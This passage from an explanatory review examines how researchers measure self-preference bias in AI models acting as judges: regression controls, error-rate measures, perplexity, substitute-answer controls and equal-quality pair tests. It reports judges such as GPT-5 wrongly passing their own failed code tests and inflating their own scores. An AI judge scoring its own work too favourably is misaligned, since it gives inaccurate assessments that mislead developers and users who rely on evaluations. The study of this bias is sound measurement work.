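The regression assumes that a judge inflates the scores of its own outputs by the same amount whether they are good or bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that the method does not separate harmful self-preference from legitimate self-preference. For example, a judge that adds 0.02 to the score of every one of its outputs has the same average self-bias as a judge that adds 0.2 to only the worst tenth, but the second is much more likely to let a bad output pass.

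### Do the results survive other analyses?

Some of these results could be due to chance. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used 90% confidence intervals, so with nine judges we should expect about one apparent self-bias even if none of them were biased. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the standard errors treat every score as independent even though one judge can give the same output six scores.

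The best way to guard against a chance result is to repeat the analysis on new data, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did with HELM-Instruct, an existing dataset in which crowd workers had rated the outputs of four models. Both AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, showed positive self-bias, and GPT-4 also showed family bias. Some of the prompts in the main study came from HELM-Instruct, but the outputs and the raters were different.

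For the other checks, Spiliopoulou and colleagues reanalysed the original data. In one, they replaced the straight-line relationship between human and judge scores with a flexible curve. In the other, they used a model designed for ordered categories. The main conclusions held in both.

They also tried using AI judges instead of humans as the reference. For instance, they could use the Llama judges' average score, leave out all outputs by Llama models, and look for bias in the remaining judges. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own outputs, and Llama 3 8B still marked its own down when another family supplied the reference.

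Finally, they removed the outputs of the weakest models. Self-bias shrank slightly for every judge but remained statistically significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Noisy human scores can look like self-bias

A regression can adjust for quality only as well as the human scores measure it. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that adjusting for a noisy measurement often produces effects that do not exist. The problem is worst when the sample is large and the measurement is moderately reliable, as is roughly the case in this study.

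Random errors in the human scores make the estimated slope too shallow, so the regression underestimates how much of a judge's score is due to quality. If we take the alpha of 0.28 as the reliability of one rater, the reliability of a three-rater average is about 0.54 by a standard formula. The estimated slope would then be roughly half the true one.

Suppose the true slope is 0.8 and the regression estimates 0.4. If a judge's outputs really are 0.05 better than those of other models, a fair judge will score them 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 higher. The estimated slope accounts for only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 of this, so the other 0.02 shows up as self-bias. That is as large as the effects Spiliopoulou and colleagues found, although a quality gap of 0.05 would be wide for models that mostly score above 0.90.

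This error makes strong models look biased towards themselves and weak models look biased against themselves. The results partly fit that pattern, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models and Llama 3 8B was among the weakest. The error could also explain why self-bias shrank when the weakest models were removed, because removing them narrowed the gaps in quality.

But noise probably doesn't explain everything. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured itself even though it is older and weaker than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the much weaker Claude v2. Noise also doesn't explain why Llama 3 8B rated its own faithfulness so harshly. Random errors largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of outputs, so if its summaries and answers had been much less faithful, their average human score should have been lower, unless the raters consistently missed the same errors.

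### Preferences that only the judge has

The regression also assumes that judges and human raters share all their other biases, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge. If a judge favors long answers and the raters don't care about length, the regression can falsely detect self-bias or miss real self-bias.

Suppose a judge adds 0.05 to every long answer, the slope is 1, and all the answers deserve 0.90:

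| | Whose answers | Share that are long | Average length bonus | True self-bias | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge writes long answers | Its own | 80% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.94 |
| | Other models' | 20% | 0.01 | – | 0.91 |
| Judge writes short answers | Its own | 20% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| | Other models' | 80% | 0.04 | – | 0.94 |

The judge that writes long answers appears to have a self-bias of 0.03, but it would give the same bonus to any author of long answers. The judge that writes short answers does add 0.03 to the scores of its own answers, but this self-bias doesn't show up because the judge gives its rivals an equal bonus for their longer answers.

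The first judge's 0.03 is arguably a real bias, since the judge ranks itself too high, but the remedy depends on the cause. Subtracting 0.03 from the judge's scores for its own answers would correct their average but leave the length bonus in place for everyone else. A rival could then move up the ranking just by writing longer answers.

If researchers suspect that a particular feature explains an apparent bias, they can add it to the regression. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did this for length, with a separate term for each judge. Judges gave longer outputs higher scores, but this association nearly disappeared once the regression included the human scores. Adding length barely changed the estimates of self-bias and family bias, so it doesn't seem to explain their results, though tone, structure and other features of style still could.

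Judges and humans differ in some of these preferences. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in chat comparisons, six AI judges gave less credit than people for length and creativity and more for bold text. The judges tended to differ from people in the same direction. This makes the check with AI reference scores more useful, because a bias shared by the judge and the reference cancels out. The results were similar with human and AI references, so a preference common to all judges is unlikely to explain them. A preference peculiar to GPT-4o or the GPT family would still be mistaken for bias with either reference.

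### An earlier approach: comparing error rates

Before this regression, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes to compare how often a judge wrongly rejects its own answers with how often it wrongly rejects a rival's. They tested eight chatbots from 2023 and earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still discuss the paper's measure and proposed explanation.

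The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Wataoka and colleagues had each judge choose between its own answer and another model's, averaged over both orders, and defined its bias as

bias = P(judge picks its own | humans prefer it) − P(judge picks the rival's | humans prefer it)

A score of 0 means that the judge agrees with people equally often in both situations. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight:

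| | Humans prefer GPT-4's answer | Humans prefer the rival's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 picks its own | 1,852 | 160 |
| GPT-4 picks the rival's | 108 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the human votes for its own answers and 42.5% of the votes for its rivals' answers. The difference between these rates gives it a bias score of 0.52. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two small open models, had the next highest scores. Three other open models had negative scores.

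By contrast, the excess defined in the first section is only 2.3 points, since GPT-4 picked its own answer in 89.9% of these pairs and humans picked it in 87.6%. When people preferred the rival's answer, GPT-4 usually still picked its own. The excess is small because people seldom preferred the rival's answer and because GPT-4 also rejected 108 of its own answers that people had preferred.

As with the model-made gold labels in the previous section, wrong votes can make even a perfect judge look biased. Suppose the judge's own answers are better in 190 of 200 pairs and voters choose the worse answer 10% of the time. The voters then prefer the judge's answer in 172 pairs and the rival's in 28, and 19 of those 28 votes are mistakes. A judge that is always right agrees with 171 of the 172 votes for its own answers (99%) but only 9 of the 28 votes for the rival's (32%), so its bias score is 0.67,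 higher than GPT-4's 0.52. Its excess is 95% − 86% = 9 points, when it should be zero. When one model is much better than its rivals, even modest voter error can look like strong self-preference, so GPT-4's score is weak evidence of bias.

### Do judges prefer text they find predictable?

Wataoka and colleagues also suggested that chat models, like the formula-based judges in the first section, favour text they find probable. They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

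perplexity = exp(−average log probability per word piece)

All the judges they could check had lower average perplexity on their own answers than on those of other models.

To see whether this affected the judges' verdicts, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and humans chose each answer. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Among pairs with similar differences in perplexity, these four judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This suggests that they were influenced by how predictable the text was and not by who wrote it.

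However, they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they had to leave the judge with the highest bias score out of the analysis. They added several Llama models and found that these also favoured predictable text more than people did. But the Chatbot Arena data had no votes on the Llama models' answers, so they could not test whether predictability explained any self-preference in those models.

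Later studies suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family bias by 61%, but the remaining bias was still significant. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures self-preference as the ratio of judges' unearned favour for their own outputs to their unearned favour for other models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the outputs that judges found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding problems, but only 1.03 on the medical conversations in HealthBench.

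## Tasks with checkable answers, and whether the judge is biased or merely unsure

On some tasks an audit needs no human opinion, because a program can check the answers. The program can compare the result of a maths problem with the known solution, run code against a set of tests, or search a reply for commas when the prompt ruled them out. Its verdicts take little effort to obtain, are consistent, don't depend on style, and avoid the noise in human scores.

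A program that checks answers can still accept faulty reasoning that ends in the right number, or a buggy function that passes a weak set of tests. It also can't determine which of two correct solutions is clearer, so these audits concentrate on plainly wrong answers and test whether the judge detects them.

### How often a judge picks its own wrong answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind the DBG score) tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series. The tasks were 500 maths problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and the short Python exercises of MBPP+. Each judge answered every question, then compared its answers with those of seven opponents, which ranged from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. It saw each pair in both orders, without model names, and could declare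 a tie.

For each opponent, they took the pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, and calculated

rate = pairs in which the judge picks its own wrong answer / all such pairs

They then averaged the seven rates. These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
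| Gemma 2 27B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

Models that were better at a task tended to have higher rates of self-preference, especially on MATH500 and MMLU, but they were also more accurate judges. On the maths problems, when Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer and only one of the two was right, its own was right about 97% of the time.

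These findings are compatible. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 200 pairs, and the judge wrote the right one in 190 of them. A judge that always picks its own answer is correct in 95% of pairs, but it picks the wrong answer in all ten of the others. A strong model makes fewer mistakes but may be no better at noticing them.

The 86.2% average probably overstates how often Qwen2.5 72B picks its own wrong solution over a correct one. The rate was 53.3% against GPT-4o, 50.0% against Mistral Small, and 100% against each of the other five opponents. Those five are weaker models that rarely solve a problem Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong, so their figures may come from very few pairs, but the average weights all seven opponents equally. Weighting every pair equally would probably bring the rate much closer to 50%.

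### Wrongly passed criteria

Rubrics of yes/no criteria remove the direct contest between two answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether this also removes self-preference. They had 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer the same prompts and grade each other's outputs and their own. Their measure starts from the judge's overestimation rate for a given author:

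overestimation rate = failed criteria that the judge marks as met / all criteria that the author's outputs fail

This is 1 minus the judge's specificity, calculated separately for each author. A lenient judge has a high rate for everyone, so they divide:

overestimation ratio = rate for the judge's own outputs / average rate for unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family because family bias would otherwise lower the ratio.

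Two of Pombal and colleagues' benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. One of them, IFEval, contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most ratios were close to 1, and they count only two as statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, because it wrongly passed 7 of the 32 instructions that it had failed to follow (21.9%), compared with an average of 14.9% for unrelated models. Two fewer errors would have brought the ratio down to about 1.05.

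The results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, were much more striking. The audit used 177 problems with 5,685 tests, and each judge had to decide whether a given program passed each test.

| Judge | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests wrongly passed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 36 points | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% (115 of 578) | 3.3% | 17 points | 5.97 |
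| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% (396 of 1,042) | 22.3% | 16 points | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% (1,629 of 2,095) | 57.9% | 20 points | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% (60 of 953) | 7.6% | −1 point | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high largely because it missed very few of other models' failures, which makes the denominator tiny. It was only moderately bad at spotting its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed the same share of its own failed tests, but its ratio is far lower because it was lenient with other models too. In a ranking, GPT-5 would gain a much bigger unfair advantage over its rivals than Haiku would. If each model only checked its own code, however, both would miss the same share of failures.

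GPT-5's self-preference is large by either measure, since it also has the widest gap in percentage points. But its programs failed few tests. Its 128 wrongly passed tests, out of 5,685, would raise its overall score by 2.3 points, while Llama 4 Maverick's 1,629 would raise its score by nearly 29 points.

A strong model's rare mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 in the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 with GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 with Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison used between 209 and 247 tests, but a single bug can make a program fail many tests, so there were fewer independent mistakes than tests. The published confidence intervals treat each test as a separate observation, so they are probably too narrow.

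### What a committee changes

A committee of judges should reduce the effect of any one member's bias towards its own outputs. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B. On LiveCodeBench, the overestimation ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18, and the ratios of three other members fell significantly too. On IFEval, none of the changes was significant.

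GPT-5 had one vote out of five, so whenever the committee wrongly passed one of GPT-5's failed tests, at least two judges from other developers had missed the failure too. Given the 4.18, part of GPT-5's original ratio of 20.15 seems to come from mistakes that are hard for any judge to see.

It also shows that a vote among judges can't correct the errors they share. On criteria that every author had failed, the five judges agreed with each other more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench). Since the right verdict was "fail" every time, this agreement can only come from shared errors.

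No program can check the criteria in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, so Pombal and colleagues took their gold labels from a panel of five models. Measured against those labels, GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of the criteria that its own answers had failed, compared with 5.4% for unrelated models, a ratio of 1.54. Allowing for its general strictness, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points too high out of 100, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

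GPT-oss-120B was on the panel, and its ratio was 1.00. When all models from its family were removed from the panel, its ratio rose to 1.26, because a judge looks fairer when it helps set the standard. GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67. This supports the finding of self-preference, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 overrates its own medical answers or the panel underrates them. The panel rated GPT-5's answers best of the 12, but physicians might have rated them even higher.

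Self-preference was also stronger on criteria about emergency referrals, where a wrong pass could be dangerous. Having written the answer increased a judge's odds of overestimation about twice as much on these criteria as on criteria without a theme, though the confidence interval is wide, from about 1.2 to 3.9 times.

### A judge that cannot solve the question

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that judges were poor at grading maths. Even when told to solve the problem first, a judge often made the same mistake as the answer it was grading. Roytburg and colleagues object to studies of self-preference because of this kind of weakness. A judge that got a question wrong will probably struggle to grade anyone's answer to it, so a test that looks only at the judge's own wrong answers covers only the questions it is least able to grade. As with the DBG score, guessing can then be mistaken for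 self-preference.

Their analysis splits the excess from the first section, the judge's win rate for itself minus the win rate it deserves, into two parts:

excess = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − m)

Here a is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer deserves to win. u is the average probability the judge assigns to its own answer when that answer deserves to lose, and m is the average when it deserves to win. Unearned credit is (1 − a) × u, and unrecognised merit is a × (1 − m).

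Suppose a judge's own answer should win in 60 of 100 pairs. The judge picks its own answer in 20 of the 40 pairs it should lose (u = 0.5) and in 48 of the 60 it should win (m = 0.8). Its unearned credit is 20 points and its unrecognised merit is 12, so the excess is 8 points. A direct count gives the same result, since the judge picks its own answer 68 times and should pick it 60 times.

Suppose another judge has answers of the same quality but flips a coin for every verdict. Its unearned credit is also 20 points, even though a coin flip can't favour anybody. Its unrecognised merit is 30 points, so its excess is −10. The rate that Chen, Wei and colleagues measured is a version of unearned credit, u, so it can't separate bias from guessing either.

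### The substitute-answer control

To separate self-preference from plain uncertainty, Roytburg and colleagues check whether the judge gives other models' wrong answers just as much credit. The control works like this:

1. Collect the questions on which the judge's answer is wrong and a rival's answer is right.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it gives its own.
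3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer to the same question from another model, and leave the rival's answer as it was.
4. Record the probability that the judge gives this substitute. If several models got the question wrong, use each of their answers and take the average.
5. Subtract the substitute's probability from the probability in step 2, average the differences over all the questions, and test whether the result is above zero.

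What remains is the judge's surplus for its own answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong maths solutions an average probability of 54.1%, and its surplus was 20.0 points, so it must have given the substitutes about 34.1%. (The 54.1% is well below the 86.2% that Chen, Wei and colleagues reported for the same judge and benchmark. They counted verdicts instead of averaging probabilities, and they gave every opponent equal weight.)

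Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 comparisons, with 16 judges and nine datasets from four earlier studies. On average, it explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results (51%) remained statistically significant. Some of the contrasts between judges are large:

| Judge | Task | Probability given to own wrong or inferior answer | Surplus over substitutes |
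|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MBPP+ | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points |

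The control supports the idea that the tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B got its high DBG score by guessing, since the model gave its own inferior answers and the substitutes almost the same probability, close to one half. Larger judges were more likely to have a real surplus. The control also changed which judges look worst. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5 72B had the largest surplus, even though it gave its own wrong programs less credit than most other judges gave theirs.

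The 89.6% needs some care because it is a simple average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge preferred the substitutes to its own answers. These partly cancel out the results in which bias remained. Capping every reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Among the results that stayed significant, which matter most, the control explains about 75% of the measured self-preference on average.

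The figure also applies only to judges that are now old, mostly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series. In a similar comparison that used yes/no criteria instead of pairs, GPT-5's rate on tests that both models had failed was still 5.5 to 12.3 times as high for itself as for the other model. Uncertainty about hard questions may explain much less of the bias in strong judges than in weak ones.

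The reason a judge passes a wrong answer matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the judge favours itself, a judge of equal ability from another developer should do better. If it can't tell whether the answer is right, a replacement of equal ability will be no better, and the audit needs a stronger judge or a trusted reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tried a version of the latter by having the judge first write its own answer separately and then use it as the reference. That can prevent the judge from copying a mistake, but it won't help when the judge's own answer is wrong. Even a correct reference only helps if the judge follows it, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies cases in which a judge's own knowledge interferes with this.

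### Is the substitute a fair comparison?

The control works only if the substitute is as bad as the judge's own answer and the judge has no other reason to treat the two differently.

A substitute from a related model can hide part of the bias. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answers a probability of 60%, wrong answers from its family 50%, and wrong answers from unrelated models 30%. The surplus is 30 points with unrelated substitutes but only 10 with related ones, because the subtraction removes the family bias too. The 10-point figure measures how much the judge favours itself over related models. A benchmark that ranks models from several developers needs the 30-point figure, which measures the judge's advantage over unrelated models.

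Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by leaving out all substitutes from the judge's own family. The average surplus rose only slightly, from about 2.0 to 2.3 points, so related substitutes are unlikely to explain their main result. But many of the judges in that average have little or no bias, so a strong family bias in one or two others would hardly change it. An audit of a single judge should use unrelated substitutes, or report both figures.

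Two wrong answers to the same problem can also differ. If a judge mistakenly computes 12 as the answer to a maths problem, it will tend to prefer any solution that arrives at 12. Its own solution will do so, but another model's wrong solution may arrive at 15. The judge could then favour its own wrong answers over another model's without any preference for its own work as such.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable benchmarks, Qwen2.5 72B's surplus fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, while Qwen2.5 32B's stayed at about 12 and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Shared conclusions may explain part of Qwen2.5 72B's surplus, but they can't explain the surplus of the other two judges. The standard errors are around 2 points, so the smaller changes may be noise.

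Another concern is that the substitutes might come from better or worse models than the judge. Across judges and datasets, the win rates of the judges and their substitutes were closely correlated (0.85), which is reassuring on average but less so for open-ended tasks, where an answer can lose narrowly or by a wide margin. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries 47.2% and the substitutes about 70%. The substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better summaries that still lost, so a negative surplus like this one is weak evidence that GPT-4 has no self-preference.

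### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

In the main experiments of Chen, Wei and colleagues, the judges gave a verdict immediately. When they reasoned step by step first, they picked their own wrong answers less often. On MATH500, the rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5 32B. A version of the 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning had a lower rate than the standard 32B model, at 34.6%, but it was judging its own answers, which contained different mistakes. The gains were smaller on MMLU, perhaps because step-by-step reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

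Roytburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their replication. With reasoning, the probability that Qwen2.5 7B assigned to its own wrong maths solutions fell only from 49.7% to 46.6%. Its surplus over substitutes rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points in maths but fell from 10.3 to −4.8 on MMLU. For Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, the surplus fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points. These comparisons are rough because the samples with and without reasoning differed greatly in size. Pombal and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not make GPT-5 fairer on IFEval either. Its overestimation ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, with wide confidence intervals.

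Reasoning probably helps a judge most when it leads to the right answer, because the judge then stops favouring the wrong one. It is less likely to help on questions the judge still can't solve. Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend testing how well a model does the work in a field before using it as a judge there, and directing human review towards the kinds of question it often gets wrong.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

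Developers mostly need judges for work that no program can check. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their findings to apply to that work too, since the likely causes of self-preference, such as familiarity with a model's own style, don't depend on whether an answer is checkable. Many open-ended tasks also have checkable parts, such as the factual claims in an essay. But style may matter more when there is no right answer, and measuring bias on maths problems can't show how much more.

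The substitute-answer control works on open-ended tasks, but it needs labels for which answers deserved to lose. For open-ended requests, translation and truthfulness, Roytburg and colleagues took these labels from the three-model panel behind the DBG score, and for news summaries they used GPT-5. The panel's members agreed fairly well with each other (kappas of 0.60 to 0.68), which shows that they had similar preferences but not that people would share them. The control also relies on items where the judge supposedly favoured its own inferior answer, and a similar panel did worst on items of this kind in the human check by Barzdukas and colleagues. If the judge's answer was in fact better than the rival's, the judge was right to give it credit, and giving it more credit than a worse substitute may also be good judgment.

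Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that their model-made labels are not definitive and may be biased themselves. They call for future studies to use human gold labels. Experts would need to rate both the substitutes and the original answers, because the control fails if either is better than its label suggests.

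## Pairs of equal quality

Over many pairs of equally good answers, a fair judge should pick its own answer about as often as the rival's. A lean in either direction is evidence of bias. This approach doesn't need a program that can check answers, so it suits open-ended work. Tests that vary only the stated author, or only one surface feature, rely on the same logic.

The hard part is finding pairs of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used two strong models to find such pairs, and measured the self-preference of 20 judges without human gold labels.

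### How the test works

1. Twenty models answered the same 100 requests from AlpacaEval, such as explaining Fermat's Last Theorem or announcing a new job on LinkedIn. This produced 2,000 answers.
2. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The average of these is the answer's quality score.
3. Two answers to the same request count as equal if their quality scores differ by 0.25 points or less.
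4. As a screen, each of the 20 models judges pairs with an obvious difference in quality. If it picks the better answer less than 80% of the time, Yang and colleagues treat its bias score as meaningless.
5. Each model compares its own answers with equally good ones by other models. It sees each pair in both orders, without names, and replies with a single letter. It gets a win only if it picks its own answer both times.
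6. The same model judges equal pairs by two other authors, one of which the researchers designate as the target. The share of pairs in which the target wins both times is the baseline.

The bias score is then

bias = share of pairs in which its own answer wins both times − share in which the target wins both times

The baseline is necessary because a fair judge won't reach 50% under the strict rule. For example, a judge that flips a coin picks its own answer in both orders only 25% of the time.

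Each model had 1,900 possible pairs (19 rivals on 100 requests), and between 1,004 and 1,396 of these counted as equal. Even Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the 20 models, counted as equal to its rival in 53% of its pairs. Some requests were too easy to separate good models from weak ones (one was just to write the word "Test"), but the benchmark scores may also be too coarse to show real differences.

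Yang and colleagues also ran a human check on hard cases, which gave 79.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.64. That is respectable for close calls, but for this design the direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. If people mostly preferred one model's answers in the remaining fifth of cases, those answers were better than their scores suggested, and the judge based on that model would be right to prefer them.

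### Results for 20 judges

The bias scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 95% confidence intervals for these two were 0.259 to 0.350 and −0.270 to −0.183. Nine of the 20 judges show the range:

| Judge | Own answer wins both times | Baseline | Bias | Correct on obvious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
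| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 | 81% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 | 51% |
| Mistral Nemo | 3.0% | 8.2% | −0.052 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The paper also reports results by type of request, in two tables that disagree. One lists Qwen3-235B-Thinking's bias on text generation as 0.86 and the other as 0.336, so only the overall figures are usable.

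Thirteen judges passed the screen. Six of them favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Yang and colleagues call the six "Machiavellian", but the test records only which answer a judge picks, and a judge that simply favoured a familiar style would make the same picks as one acting strategically.

The screen is rough. The published p-values suggest that each judge saw about 100 obvious pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B passed with 81% and Gemma 3 12B failed with 78%, a difference that could easily be chance. GLM-4.5-Air got only 52% of the obvious pairs right, yet its baseline implies that it gave the same verdict in both orders on about 83% of close pairs of answers by other authors. A judge that consistent must be responding to something in the answers, so either it judges quality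 very differently from the benchmark judges or something went wrong in the screen.

Yang and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias as a judge. Accuracy on pairs with an obvious difference did not guarantee fairness either. DeepSeek-V3.2 was as accurate on those pairs as the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324, which was nearly neutral, but it had the second-highest bias of all the judges.

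By contrast, Chen and colleagues found with their DBG score that larger models showed less self-preference than smaller ones. Guessing may explain part of the disagreement, since it can inflate a small judge's DBG score. In the test by Yang and colleagues, a judge that guesses also guesses on the baseline pairs, so it scores near zero.

### What the baseline removes

The baseline cancels only the effect of how decisive the judge is, although Yang and colleagues intended it to cancel the judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers or a certain style.

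Take an equal pair by two other authors, X and Y. The judge either picks X both times, picks Y both times, or changes its verdict with the order. If it loves X's style, X wins more often, but Y wins less often by the same amount. X is the target about as often as Y, so the two effects cancel, whatever the judge's tastes are. What remains is

baseline = ½ × share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders

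This holds on average if the target is chosen at random, so the baseline can never go much above 0.5. The highest of the 20 baselines was 0.434.

A judge's preference for a feature that its own answers happen to have still counts as self-preference. For example, a judge might always pick an answer with bullet points over one without, and otherwise pick whichever answer comes first. Suppose the judge and half of its rivals write with bullet points. The judge's own answer then wins in both orders in 50% of pairs, because half of its rivals don't use bullet points. In pairs by two other authors, exactly one answer has bullet points half the time, and that answer is the target in half of those cases, so the baseline is 25%. The judge gets a bias score of +0.25 even though it would treat any author who used bullet points the same way.

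The formula also shows that the bias score depends on decisiveness. If a judge is equally consistent on its own pairs and on other people's, then

bias = consistency × (share of consistent verdicts for its own answer − ½)

LongCat-Flash-Chat was consistent on about 87% of the baseline pairs and chose its own answer in roughly 85% of those consistent verdicts, compared with about 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mistral Nemo chose its own answer even less often, in about 18% of its consistent verdicts, but its bias score of −0.052 looks mild because it was consistent on only 16% of pairs. Llama 3.2 3B was consistent on only 1.4%. Position bias decided nearly all its verdicts, so its score was almost certain to be near zero. An audit should therefore report how often a judge is consistent separately from how often it chooses its own answer when it is consistent.

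An audit could help remove the effect of tastes that judges share by giving the same pairs to other judges and subtracting their rate of picking the first judge's answer from the first judge's own rate. A taste peculiar to the first judge would remain, and the audit would need pairs matched on style to distinguish it from a preference for the judge's own work as such. The substitute-answer control of Roytburg and colleagues has the same limitation, because a substitute may match the original in outcome but not in style.

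Ansari and colleagues avoid matching by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Besides the medical questions, they had the same eight models conduct 200 consultations with a simulated patient, and judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first overall after two turns and last after eight. In its own judgments, its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Yet at every length it ranked its conversations between 0.38 and 0.62 places higher than the other judges did. Comparing judges on the same text can therefore reveal a bias even when quality changes greatly.

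On the medical questions, all eight judges favoured their own answers, including Claude Opus 5 (by 0.97 places) and Claude Sonnet 5 (by 0.65). Yang and colleagues found the opposite for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models, tasks and methods all differ, so it's unclear which explains the reversal, but it would be unwise to assume from the earlier result that Claude judges underrate their own answers.

### Judging one dimension at a time

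Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having four of the most biased judges decide which answer was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn before giving a verdict. The idea is that a familiar style can sway a general impression more easily than five specific decisions. The average bias fell by 31.5%, while asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased it slightly.

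LongCat-Flash-Chat accounted for most of the improvement, with a reduction of 69.9%. The reductions for the other three judges (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma models) must have averaged between 10% and 20%, depending on how the overall average was calculated. The paper describes the final verdict as a majority vote across the five dimensions. However, its published prompt allows the judge to output only a single letter, so nobody could count the five votes or check that the judge had made them.

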